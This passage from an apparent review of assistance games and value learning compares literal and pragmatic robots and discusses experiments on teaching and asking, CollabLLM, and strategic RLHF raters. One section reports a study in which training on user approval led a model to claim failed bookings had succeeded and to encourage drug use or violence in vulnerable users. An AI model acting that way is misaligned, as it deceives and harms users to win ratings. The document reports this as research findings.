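If almost nobody wants the wide shape, a block at the side is usually not meant as a lesson, and the pragmatic robot should expect lessons only if nearly everyone gives them. If 30 per cent want it, the literal robot is the riskier choice unless teachers are rare. The theorem holds in all three rows. A designer who cares only about the worst case should choose the literal robot, but one who cares about the average has to find out how many people teach.

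### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the paths people took across the coloured grid, counting how often each robot correctly guessed which of the eight goals a person had. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching.

The pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach, the group it was supposed to understand better, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. It did better than the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed its model exactly, so the problem must be that real teachers differ from the model.

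One difference is that some people don't teach even when asked to. The expert model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the people who were just doing the task, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of those told to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70 per cent taught and the rest acted as experts, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one at 90 per cent, so the people who didn't teach explain only part of the result. Real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways that reduce the literal robot's accuracy less.

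Milli and Dragan tried to fix this with a model in which a person can switch between teaching and doing from one move to the next. It predicted the paths much better than either of the original models, but the robot's guesses didn't improve.

They use a small example to show how this can happen. Suppose three people want A and six want B. Of those who want A, two do x and one does y. Of those who want B, two do y and four do z. One model gets all these frequencies right. A second model wrongly predicts that people who want B do y two thirds of the time. With either model, the robot can identify the goal from x or z, so only y is ambiguous. If the robot starts by treating the goals as equally likely and then sees y, the first model leaves them equally likely. The second gives B a probability of two thirds, which is right, because two of the three people who did y wanted B.

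The second model does better here because its error compensates for the robot's wrong prior. If the robot knew that B was twice as common, the accurate model would also make the better inferences. In the grid experiment all eight goals were equally common, so this can't explain why the pragmatic robot did badly. The example proves only that predicting behaviour and inferring goals are different tasks, and that a designer has to check goal inference directly.

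Human observers did better than the pragmatic robot. In *Communication in Action*, the experimenters told some observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. This multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 1.14, with no sign that it helped less, or did harm, when the demonstrator had only been doing the task. People may be able to drop the assumption when a path looks ordinary. A program that started out unsure whether the demonstrator was teaching could also partly distinguish, from their paths, the demonstrators who were teaching from those who were only doing the task. Expecting to be taught therefore needn't make inferences worse, although a fixed model of how people teach can.

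These comparisons all use demonstrations from the same small group of people, so they can't show how either robot would perform on other tasks. The demonstrators also never saw how a robot responded to them.

### Whether control answers the theorem

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, no matter how accurate its model of her is, and so gives her more control over the outcome. They add that this reduces the overconfidence of literal robots.

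The claim about control holds in the block game. The human can get only the tall shape with the literal robot, but she can get either shape with the pragmatic robot, whether or not she intends to teach.

But an expert still earns 1.2 with the pragmatic robot and 1.6 with the literal one. She has more control with the pragmatic robot but doesn't know it, and half the time when she wants the tall shape, she accidentally asks for the wide one. If the robot's prior is right and her behaviour never changes, the reply therefore doesn't answer the theorem, because it replaces average reward with the range of goals she could achieve as the measure of success.

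That measure matters because the literal robot's average doesn't show that people who want the wide shape never get it. With the pragmatic robot, even experts get the shape they want at least half the time, whichever shape it is.

The pragmatic robot can also earn more reward if the robot's prior is wrong. Suppose the robot still expects the wide shape 20 per cent of the time, but people actually want it half the time. The literal robot then earns 1 on average and the pragmatic robot earns 1.5, even if everyone acts as an expert. The pragmatic robot does better whenever people want the wide shape more than a third of the time. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because a literal robot with the wrong prior is no longer the best response to an expert.

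The theorem also treats the human's behaviour as fixed, but people can learn. Somebody who wants the tall shape and gets the wide one can see how the robot interpreted her block, and put it on top next time. Once everybody has learned this, the team earns 2. With the original prior, the pragmatic robot earns 0.4 less per shape than the literal one before people learn and 0.4 more afterwards, so it earns more overall if people build more shapes with it after learning the code than before. A person who wants the wide shape from a literal robot has nothing useful to learn, because neither of her moves works.

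This seems the best version of the reply, but it depends on people noticing the robot's mistakes and working out what to do differently. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac support their argument with proofs and a simulated block-building task. They did not test people, so their results can't show whether people would use the control that a pragmatic robot gives them.

### An experiment that could settle it

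A decisive experiment would give people a job they want done and a robot that can help. The block game would work if the experimenters paid people for each correct block, whether they or the robot placed it. The payment would set the reward, and people probably feel less strongly about the shape of a tower than about unfair offers.

The experimenters would tell one group that the robot never learns, tell a second that it learns from what they do, and ask a third to teach it. The second group matters most, because the forecast is about people who know the robot learns but haven't been asked to teach it. Within each group, the experimenters would randomly assign each person to a literal or a pragmatic robot. Both robots would have to respond during the game so that people could adapt to them.

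The experiment would also need some rounds in which the informative move loses a few points, and it would need to vary the number of shapes that the robot later builds alone. If people teach for the sake of shared reward, they should teach more when the robot has more work ahead, less when teaching loses more points, and not at all once the experimenters announce that the robot is about to be wiped. If they teach out of habit or because they feel watched, these changes should make little difference.

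People would need to practise with the controls first, so that the experimenters didn't mistake exploration for teaching. They would also need several sessions, because the original forecast is about experienced users. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed users of a navigation robot for blind people and found that their early behaviour didn't always match their later preferences.

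Some participants should be able to see what the robot has learned. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, point out that people usually can't see this, and found that their teaching could improve when the robot indicated which action it considered right to take next. If participants taught only when they had this feedback, the obstacle would be their knowledge of the robot, since the feedback doesn't change their incentives.

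The main result should be the total reward, including whatever people gave up to teach, because accuracy alone would make every lesson look worthwhile. The experimenters should also report the total reward separately for each goal and repeat the test with a robot whose prior is wrong, since the case for control is strongest when the prior is wrong. With the original prior of 20 per cent, the choice between the robots depends on whether more than half of people teach. A sample of 100 would estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 400 to within about 5. If the second group behaved like the first and only the third group taught, designers who wanted lessons would have to ask people to teach.

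## Whether the effect is an artefact of small models

Most of the games so far are small enough to solve by hand, and a sceptic could say they contain teaching only for that reason. They offer a choice of two shapes or four recipes. The robot usually starts with the correct prior. The human has to hint with blocks and ingredients because the rules don't let her say what she wants. A researcher worked out the policies in advance and assigned one to each player. A real person with a vague wish and a machine trained on data might not behave this way.

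Some of this is an objection to the argument itself, and some of it is an objection to the evidence.

### What the argument needs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a shared reward gives the human a reason to teach, and they assume nothing about the size of the game. The human has this reason as long as she knows the goal and the robot doesn't, the robot will later act on what it learns, and she can take an informative action without sacrificing too much reward.

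The number of goals can still affect how much a lesson helps. Suppose the robot has to pick one of n equally likely goals, and earns 1 only if it picks the right one. The human can give one of three possible hints, which raises the robot's chance of success from 1/n to 3/n. With six goals, the chance rises from 17 to 50 per cent. With a million goals, it rises by only two in a million, so she has little reason to give the hint. The sceptic is therefore right about single hints in tasks like this.

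Now suppose the goal consists of k separate yes-or-no details, and the robot earns 1 for each detail it gets right. There are 2ᵏ goals, but a hint that settles one detail raises the expected reward by ½ whether k is 2 or 2,000. Building a house is closer to this case, because a robot that knows only where the walls go can still build them. Whether hints stay valuable as the number of goals grows therefore depends on whether partial knowledge of the goal is useful.

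A wrong prior is more likely to stop the robot from asking than to stop the human from teaching. To teach, the human only needs a fair idea of how the robot will respond to her, but a robot with a badly wrong prior may expect to gain nothing by asking.

Letting the human speak makes teaching easier. But the human would then no longer need the stranger lessons, such as a meaningful pause in the kitchen, so those lessons depend on the ban on speech.

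The argument doesn't rebut the complaint about researchers computing the policies, because it doesn't show that anybody will find the best pair of policies. Even the 2026 learning theorems specify which algorithm the human uses, so experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training produces teaching and asking.

### More recipes

For a few years, researchers couldn't solve much larger games because the imaginary coordinator had exponentially many rules to choose from. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to avoid listing these rules.

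Their method works backwards from the end of the game and considers one robot plan at a time. A plan σ specifies the robot's action now, a_R, and the plan v(a_H) that it will follow after each human action a_H. The human knows the goal, so for any given plan it is easy to calculate what each of her actions is worth:

Q_H(s, a_H, σ) = Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) · α_v(a_H)(s′).

Here the state s includes her goal, T is the probability of each next state s′, and α is the value of the robot's later plan in that state. The value of the whole plan is then

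α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a_H of Q_H(s, a_H, σ).

For each robot plan, the planner takes the maximum value over the human's actions separately for each goal, instead of searching through rules that assign an action to every goal. It can do this because the plan already fixes how the robot will respond to every action, so what she should do if she wants soup doesn't affect what she should do if she wants a sandwich. With three human actions and ten goals, the planner compares 30 values per robot plan instead of 59,049 rules. The robot uses its belief about her goal only at the end, when it picks the plan with the highest average value over the goals it considers possible.

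Malik and colleagues prove that this shortcut never discards the optimal policy. It also works if the human makes mistakes, provided the mistakes depend on the values of her actions, as in the Boltzmann model. The maximum then becomes an average over the actions she might take.

The new and standard methods were compared on cooking problems in which both players earn a reward of 1 if they make the dish the human wants. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new method took 0.11 seconds, about 3,500 times faster. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new method solved a problem with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. With a third ingredient, the standard method didn't finish within two hours, and the new method took five seconds. Combined with approximate planning, the new method solved a problem with about ten billion states.

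The solutions to these larger problems still contain teaching. In one, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, while soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with meat. An expert who wants soup may start with any ingredient, and one who wants a sandwich may start with meat or bread, so her first move often leaves the robot unsure. In the optimal pair of strategies, the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Malik and colleagues call this waiting pure signalling, because it would only waste a turn if she were cooking alone.

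The waiting needn't reduce the team's reward, though. If each player has two turns, the team has four actions, and a sandwich needs only three ingredients. Starting with bread would also have worked, as it does in the dissertation's game with the same two meals. This is another case where the human teaches by departing from expert behaviour without giving up any reward.

With three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always made the right dish, while an expert paired with a literal robot failed up to half the time. For four recipes, Malik and colleagues also mixed the pairs, which makes it possible to see which player was responsible for the improvement. These are the rates of success when the robot expects a human who makes no mistakes:

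| Simulated human | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, no mistakes | 70% | 74% |
| Expert, Boltzmann mistakes | 38% | 36% |
| Teacher, no mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| Teacher, Boltzmann mistakes | 97% | 96% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the human. Even a robot that doesn't assume she is teaching understands her when she does. In the block game with a low prior, her teaching made no difference unless the robot changed too. Here the robot starts by treating all the recipes as equally likely, so modest evidence is enough to change its choice. A literal robot that expected Boltzmann mistakes did worse, at about 75 per cent with both kinds of teacher.

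The same researchers ran a small pilot with 12 people, who cooked with both robots in problems with two to five recipes. Overall, the pragmatic robot's advantage was too small to be statistically significant. The two robots did about equally well with two, three and four recipes, but the pragmatic one did significantly better with five. If the effect were an artefact of having few goals, it should have shrunk as the number of recipes grew. But five is still a small number, and each robot played only 12 games at that level.

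The experimenters told participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that didn't, so the pilot can't show that people teach without being prompted. Many participants described behaving similarly with both robots. One said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible, whichever robot she had. This makes sense if she cared about the meal, because even the observer learns more from a good lesson.

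### Two networks and a shared score

Malik and colleagues still computed both policies, but in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, two neural networks, a principal and an assistant, learned theirs by trial and error. Only the principal could see which of two kinds of object to collect. The experimenters withheld the reward until the end of each task so that the assistant couldn't work out the target from its score. They gave neither network a bonus for giving or gaining information.

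In the first experiment, the networks had ten steps to collect objects on a grid of 25 squares. In one version, every move the principal made reduced the shared reward by 0.4, so it was better to leave the collecting to the assistant. The average rewards were:

| Assistant | Earned by the principal | Earned by the assistant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | – | 1.2 |
| Trained without a memory | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
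| Trained with a memory | 0.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Can see the target | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

An assistant with a memory could learn the target from a single move by the principal, or from the principal staying still. When the assistant could see the target, the principal earned nothing itself and apparently left all the work to the assistant. This pattern fits the theory, since the principal does more when the assistant has something to learn. But a step onto the right object earns 1 and loses 0.4, so even a principal that ignored the assistant would have had a reason to take it, and the pattern isn't clear evidence of a sacrifice.

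In the second experiment, each network could see only the squares next to it, and the objects were around the edge of the grid. The assistant followed the principal until it saw a move that revealed the target, then left to collect on its own. It gave up early chances to collect in order to watch, which is the kind of information-seeking the theory predicts.

In the third experiment, the assistant did something very like asking a question. There was one object on a tiny grid, and in half the tasks the assistant could see whether the object was worth collecting. When it couldn't, the assistant moved to where the principal would see it. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards the object only if the assistant should collect it.

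A question is useful here because it lets the principal answer only when the assistant needs the information. If the object is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, an uninformed assistant expects 0 whether it collects the object or leaves it. A clear answer raises that to ½, but the principal loses some reward, c, by moving to give it. If the principal always volunteered the answer, it would lose c even in tasks where the assistant already knew. If it waits for a question, it loses c only in the half of tasks where the assistant doesn't know. The question therefore saves c/2 per task on average, without any reward for asking.

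By answering, the principal gave up reward so that the assistant could earn more, which is the trade-off in the inequality for teaching. Each of the principal's moves reduced the reward by 0.1, and on average it earned −0.1 per task while the assistant earned 0.5.

The setting still favoured questions. The experimenters were looking for a game in which questions would appear, and they made the assistant's knowledge uncertain to discourage the principal from volunteering information. There were only eight possible tasks, and the networks trained on all of them. So the experiment shows that questions can emerge from a shared score, but not how often they will.

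In the last experiment, the networks received images instead of grids of data, and the objects were lemons and plums. Ten people then took the role of principal, each playing 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 alone. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 without it, compared with 4.6 for two networks trained together. In 12 per cent of the games with people, the assistant always collected the wrong fruit. Without those games, the average rose to 4.7, so the gap came from misunderstandings about which fruit to collect, not from poor teamwork once the assistant had identified it.

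The networks had evidently developed habits that people didn't share. In the second experiment, too, each pair tended to open with a move in the same direction, but that direction varied between pairs. Training with images was also unreliable. Even with the more stable of two methods, 64 per cent of runs collapsed to almost no reward, so many networks never learned to teach or ask, although the shared reward made both worthwhile.

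These results address the objection about computed policies fairly well, but not the one about small games, because there were only two kinds of object to choose from.

### Ten to the power of 400 houses

Laidlaw and colleagues' simplified Minecraft game has the opposite strengths. The players move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations with ten types of block, which gives them over 20,000 possible actions. A house can take up at most 9 × 8 × 8 of those locations, but that still leaves more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many for anyone to list them or give the robot an exact probability for each one.

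The assistant has to learn its expectations from examples. Its neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs: how promising each action is, how much reward to expect, which type of block probably belongs at each location, and what the human will probably do next. The block predictions serve as an approximate belief about the goal. A search procedure simulates possible futures, using the network to predict the human's responses and the rewards. This search procedure comes from AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess. AlphaZero didn't need the last two outputs because those games have known rules and visible goals.

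Each simulated reply from the human changes the network's prediction of the house, so the search can value an action partly for what the reply will reveal. This can in principle give the assistant a reason to gather information. The assistant contributed nothing without a memory, but built about a quarter of the house with one.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with two trained by imitation. Without seeing the plan, the first learned to predict what a human builder would do next, much as code-completion programs predict what a programmer will type. The second started from the first and then learned to copy an expert human assistant. A simulated human needed 245 actions alone, 240 with the first imitator, 241 with the second and 179 with the assistant trained on the shared reward. Each imitator built 2 or 3 per cent of the house, while the assistant trained on the shared reward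 built 26 per cent.

The second imitator had few examples to learn from, since the expert took part in only half of the 18 recorded sessions. The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of an assistant's behaviour become its reward. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that people can't easily rate single actions in this game, because most actions are just steps in some direction. The result is strong evidence against these two imitators, but it doesn't show how RLHF would perform.

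After a practice round, sixteen people then built a house under four conditions in random order: alone, with the second imitator, with the assistant trained on the shared reward, and with an expert human. They rated the imitator 1.7 out of 5, the assistant 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone.

This assistant learned to dig out a foundation after the human had marked its outline, and to finish a roof while she worked elsewhere on the house. Participants were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. Laidlaw and colleagues describe some of this as understanding pragmatic communication, but a literal reading of the human's actions would explain the learning from corrections just as well. The human earns a point by breaking a misplaced block, so an expert who ignored the assistant would break it too. The assistant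 only has to infer that similar blocks are probably wrong as well.

The simulations in this experiment can't test whether teaching emerges from the shared reward, because Laidlaw and colleagues fixed the human's policy before they trained the assistant, and in their formal model that policy doesn't depend on the assistant's belief. In practice, they also let the policy use the history of play, because this predicted real people better, and they based it partly on recordings of people working with a human assistant. If those people taught, the simulated human might copy their teaching, but it wouldn't have emerged from the shared reward.

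The 16 participants were free to teach the assistant, and it would have learned from them. But counting their actions can't show whether they chose any of those actions to inform the assistant, or what they gave up by doing so.

Asking had a better chance to emerge because the assistant, though it can't use words, can place a block and see whether the human breaks it. A wrong block reduces the reward by 1 and breaking it restores that 1, so a wrong trial block wastes only the assistant's and the human's time. The assistant could also use the human's response to learn about every similar block in the house. But the results don't separate trial blocks from ordinary mistakes, so they don't show whether the assistant ever placed a block to find something out.

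The experiment shows that an assistant can learn about an enormous space of goals from behaviour, and can help before it knows the whole goal. It supports the answer to the few-goals objection, since each part of a house is useful on its own. But the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior was still about right. Pairing it with someone who wanted a ship would have tested that prior harder.

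### Letting the human say it

In a conversation, the human can say what she wants, but people often begin with a vague request. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF gives a language model little incentive to ask for clarification, because it rewards single replies, and a confident answer may look better than a question. An assistance game instead rewards the outcome of the whole conversation.

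In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model in roughly this way. To score a possible reply, they simulated several ways the conversation might continue and averaged the scores of the resulting conversations. A second language model played the user. It knew the goal and had instructions to behave like a typical user. The tasks were editing a document, writing code and solving a mathematics problem.

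The trained model did ask questions, in one example about the tone of an essay before writing it. The best version for mathematics solved 16.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 11.0 per cent before the training and 12.5 per cent for the original model with an instruction to ask questions. Its conversations were also shorter. The instructed model sometimes asked unnecessary questions, much like a robot that gets a bonus for information.

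But the questions may not have come from the outcome alone. The score for a conversation was

task success − min(λ × length, 1) + judge's score,

where λ sets the penalty for length and the judge is another language model that rates the conversation from 0 to 1 for qualities such as engagement and interactivity. A question can raise the judge's score even if the answer is useless. This is a separate objective for interaction, and the claim about assistance games is that no such objective is needed.

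One comparison partly separates the influence of the later conversation from that of the judge. For document editing, Wu and colleagues also trained a version on the same three terms without looking at later turns. The versions that looked one to three turns ahead produced better documents with less text to read, so the later conversation mattered as well as the judge. They also scored higher for interactivity, but the training rewarded interactivity directly. Testing the claim would require a version that looks ahead and is scored on task success alone, and none of the six versions in this comparison did both.

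In a study with 201 people, those who wrote documents with the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and spent 10.4 per cent less time than those who used models without this training. These figures confirm that the result is useful, but they don't show why the model asks questions.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose an experiment in which a language model's messages are its actions and a judge checks only whether the user's task is complete at the end. They expect clarifying questions to emerge. Even without the judge, there would be some doubt about where those questions came from, because a language model has read many human questions and can already ask them before anyone trains it on outcomes. The networks that collected fruit had no such examples, so their question could only have come from the training. For a language model, a more informative test is whether it asks when the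 answer is worth the user's time and stops when it isn't, and the proposed experiment is suitable for testing this.

The claim that users learn to teach would still need a separate test. A simulated user with fixed instructions will explain as much as those instructions imply, whatever the assistant does with the explanation. Experimenters would have to train the simulated user, as well as the assistant, on the outcome, or watch real people over many conversations.

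The charge that teaching and asking appear only in games solved by hand is therefore wrong, but no single experiment here drops all of the simplifying assumptions at once. The experiments with free players have few goals, and those with many goals fix the human's side:

| Study | Could the human's teaching emerge? | Could the robot's asking emerge? | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, computed policies | Yes | Hardly, since the robot could only cook or wait | Teaching |
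| Malik and colleagues, 12 people | Yes, but the experimenters had mentioned teaching | Hardly, for the same reason | Some signs of teaching |
| *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, two networks | Yes | Yes, through movement | Both, with only two kinds of object |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, simulated human | No, because her policy was fixed | Yes, through trial blocks | Learning from behaviour and corrections; no clear evidence of asking |
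| Laidlaw and colleagues, 16 people | Yes, but the study didn't measure it | Yes, through trial blocks | Useful help; no clear evidence of either |
| Wu and colleagues, simulated user | No, because her instructions were fixed | Yes, but the reward included interactivity | Questions, possibly rewarded directly |

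## What follows for the design of value learning

Most AI assistants learn what people want partly from ratings. In an assistance game, a rating can be an action like any other, and a person may choose it to influence the system as well as to report her opinion.

### Ratings that are meant to steer

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers that score higher, while keeping it close to the version from the first stage.

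The reward model usually assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))],

where r is the score. This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1. It treats every label as a noisy report of what the person likes, so the reward model is a literal robot. If she picks B only to push the system in some direction, training still raises B's score relative to A's.

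People do steer systems in this way. Cen and colleagues gave 750 people a music player and told half of them that they would get personal recommendations at the end. Participants then read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. Those who read that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that it relied on listening time. The promise of recommendations also changed people's behaviour on almost every measure. The experiment shows that a designer who explains the algorithm to users will change the data it learns from. It doesn't show how much enjoyment people would give up to teach the system, because pressing a button takes little effort.

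Part of the problem is that listeners have one button for two messages. The listener who skips a song she likes can't tell the service that she enjoyed it but doesn't want more of the same. If she had one control for "I liked this" and another for "play more like this", she would have no reason to answer either untruthfully. The drawback is that some people won't make the effort to use a second button.

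Feedback can also depend on how good the system already is. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which trainers judged an action by whether it improved on the learner's current behaviour, so the same action could earn praise at first and criticism later. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) found that people watching an agent learn gave similar behaviour quite different scores, and suggests that they reward effort early on and expect results later. A designer can allow for this by storing each rating with the version of the system being rated, though old ratings become less useful for training new versions.

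Some odd labels are not attempts to teach, though. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer preference questions without having an opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A pragmatic reward model would misread these answers as deliberate signals. Designers can check for this by repeating some of the comparisons, and by varying what they tell raters about how the system will use their answers, as Cen and colleagues did. Raters are probably steering the system if their ratings change with the explanation, and probably guessing if their ratings change when they see the same comparison with the same explanation.

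### When the raters disagree with each other

An assistance game has one human, whose reward the robot shares. In RLHF, many people train one model, and they may want different things from it. If they do, a person can exaggerate their preferences to give them more weight than other people's.

Suppose three annotators rate how cautious an assistant should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 4, 5 and 9. If the developer uses the average, the assistant is set to 6, and the first annotator can bring that down to 4.67, closer to the 4 she wants, by answering 0. If the developer uses the median, the setting is 5 whether she answers 4 or 0, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

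*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for whole policies. A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can do better by misreporting. The paper shows that existing methods are not strategyproof, and that a single strategic labeler can make the result of one of them almost arbitrarily bad. In its example, the labeler disagrees strongly with everybody else and gets her way by overstating a preference about something that nobody, including her, cares about.

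Strategyproof methods also have a serious drawback. In the worst case, any such method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best achievable welfare, or a tenth with ten labelers. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method based on medians that is only approximately strategyproof. Its policy approaches the best one as the number of labelers and the amount of data increase, under assumptions that include being able to adjust each feature of the system's behaviour independently.

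Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that in their model a strategyproof method amounts to offering each person a menu that depends only on what the others have reported, and giving her the item she likes best. The median works this way. If the other answers are 5 and 9, the first annotator can get any setting from 5 to 9, and she likes 5 best. They also show that people can't gain by exaggerating if the system counts only which option each person prefers in each case, and ignores how strongly. But then it can't distinguish an annotator who slightly prefers more caution from one whom a careless answer could seriously harm.

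Payments could encourage honesty instead, though Kleine Buening and colleagues think they are often impractical. *Users as Annotators* (2025) adds that contracts and test questions aren't feasible when the feedback comes from ordinary anonymous users.

The right response to strategic feedback therefore depends on whose goals the system serves. With a single labeler, the 1/k limit is 1, so strategyproofness need not sacrifice anything. A personal assistant can let its user exaggerate and try to understand what she means by it. A model trained by thousands of people needs limits on how much any one of them can influence it, even though those limits also discard some honest information about how much people care.

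### Rewarding the outcome instead of approval

In an assistance game, the robot's reward depends on what happens and on θ. A system trained on thumbs-up ratings gets its reward from the user's opinion, which depends on what she has seen and been told. She can still teach such a system and it can still ask her questions, but it may also be able to raise its reward by changing what she believes.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training on such ratings does. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and training favoured the kinds of reply that had earned a thumbs-up. The conversations began from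 about 128,000 prompts and covered therapy, political questions, advice about risky choices, and bookings.

In the booking conversations, the user wanted something like a plane ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that she couldn't see. Users tended to give a low rating if the model mentioned the error. During training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the user from taking the trip, for example by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Sometimes it ignored the failure and asked her for more details.

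No answer from the user could have repaired the booking tool, so the model could not have increased its reward by learning more about where she wanted to go. It could do so only by influencing her rating. If the model had instead been rewarded for her getting a ticket, lying would not have helped, but reporting the error could have, if she could book some other way.

Training on approval can also reward a model for using information about its users in harmful ways. In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues made some users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the model for encouraging things like drug use or violence. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage such behaviour, while it behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

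Such a small group matters because a model can increase its average reward by identifying who is vulnerable, just as a robot in an assistance game can do better by finding out who likes strong coffee. Suppose sensible advice earns +1 from 98 users in a hundred and −1 from the other two, and harmful encouragement does the reverse. Giving everyone sensible advice earns 0.96 on average, but a model that can tell the users apart can earn 1 by giving each group the response it rewards.

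Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training had little effect on the therapy model's behaviour, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another language model worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem.

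The users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. Harmful behaviour also emerged in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are small models from 2024, so the experiments can't show how often today's assistants would do the same. They do show that the incentive is strong enough for ordinary training to produce this behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest rewarding a coding assistant for how well the finished program does on the developer's tests, some of which would be hidden from the user. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs that the user would never notice. Laidlaw and colleagues haven't tested this idea or their proposal to have a language model judge whole conversations. Williams and colleagues suspect that such judges can be gamed too. A record that the assistant can't alter, such as a test result or a bank's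 confirmation, is safer where one exists.

Outcomes often arrive late, and many can't be measured without asking the user, so the assistant still needs her opinion as evidence about θ. If it treats a complaint as evidence, it has a reason to find out what went wrong, whereas losing reward for the complaint would encourage it to prevent her from complaining.

### Should a question earn a bonus?

In practice, the designer will be somewhat wrong about how much a question burdens the user, and the assistant will have somewhat wrong beliefs about her. Without these errors, a bonus for asking questions would look wasteful.

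Suppose a question costs the user c and the designer's estimate of that cost is ĉ. Without a bonus, the assistant asks when

VOI > ĉ.

With a bonus of B for each question, it asks when

VOI > ĉ − B.

A flat bonus of B has the same effect as assuming that the user's time is worth less than the designer thinks. This corrects the designer's estimate of c if it was too high by exactly B, but if the estimate was right, each extra question leaves the user worse off by up to B.

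The burden on the user varies from person to person, so no single estimate or bonus will suit everybody. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) gives a robot's planner a penalty for the user's teaching effort. In its simulations, the penalty for teaching the robot a skill is 50 when the teacher is experienced and 200 when the teacher is a novice. A designer could start with a typical penalty and adjust it for each user, for instance by raising it when the user keeps dismissing questions.

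A bonus for asking questions is easiest to justify when the assistant is overconfident. Suppose a wrong choice would lose the user 50, a clear answer would prevent it, and being asked would lose her 2. Asking is worthwhile if the assistant would otherwise be wrong more than 4 per cent of the time. If it puts its chance of error at 2 per cent, it values the answer at 1 and doesn't ask. If it is really wrong 10 per cent of the time, the answer is worth 5, and the user loses 3 on average by not being asked. A bonus of 1.5 would fix this, because the assistant would then ask any question whose answer it valued at more than 0.5. But it would also ask questions whose answers really were worth only 0.6, and each of these would leave the user 1.4 worse off.

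The designer can avoid this by checking the assistant's confidence against its record. If the assistant puts its chance of being wrong at 2 per cent but is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the designer can correct the probability. The assistant will then value the answer at 5 and ask without a bonus, and will still skip the question worth 0.6. The designer needs enough past cases in which somebody found out whether the choice was right.

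| What the designer gets wrong | Without a bonus | With a bonus of B per question |
|---|---|---|
| Price of her time too low by d | Asks questions that lose her up to d | Asks questions that lose her up to d + B, but no more than c |
| Price of her time too high by d | Skips questions that would gain her up to d | Asks some of these, and exactly the right ones if B = d |
| Assistant too sure what she wants | Skips useful questions | Asks some of these, along with useless ones |
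| Assistant not sure enough | Asks too much | Asks even more |
| Assistant misunderstands her answers | Acts on wrong readings | Collects more answers to misread |

A bonus for asking questions also rewards questions asked only to earn it. In the booking experiment, the model asked for more details when it encountered an error, and a program that counted questions would have scored this as good behaviour.

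### Showing the user what the assistant believes

A user who can't see what an assistant believes may not know what to correct. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), one participant describes an assistant that kept changing code to fit the first requirement it had received. The participant could stop this only by starting again in a new environment.

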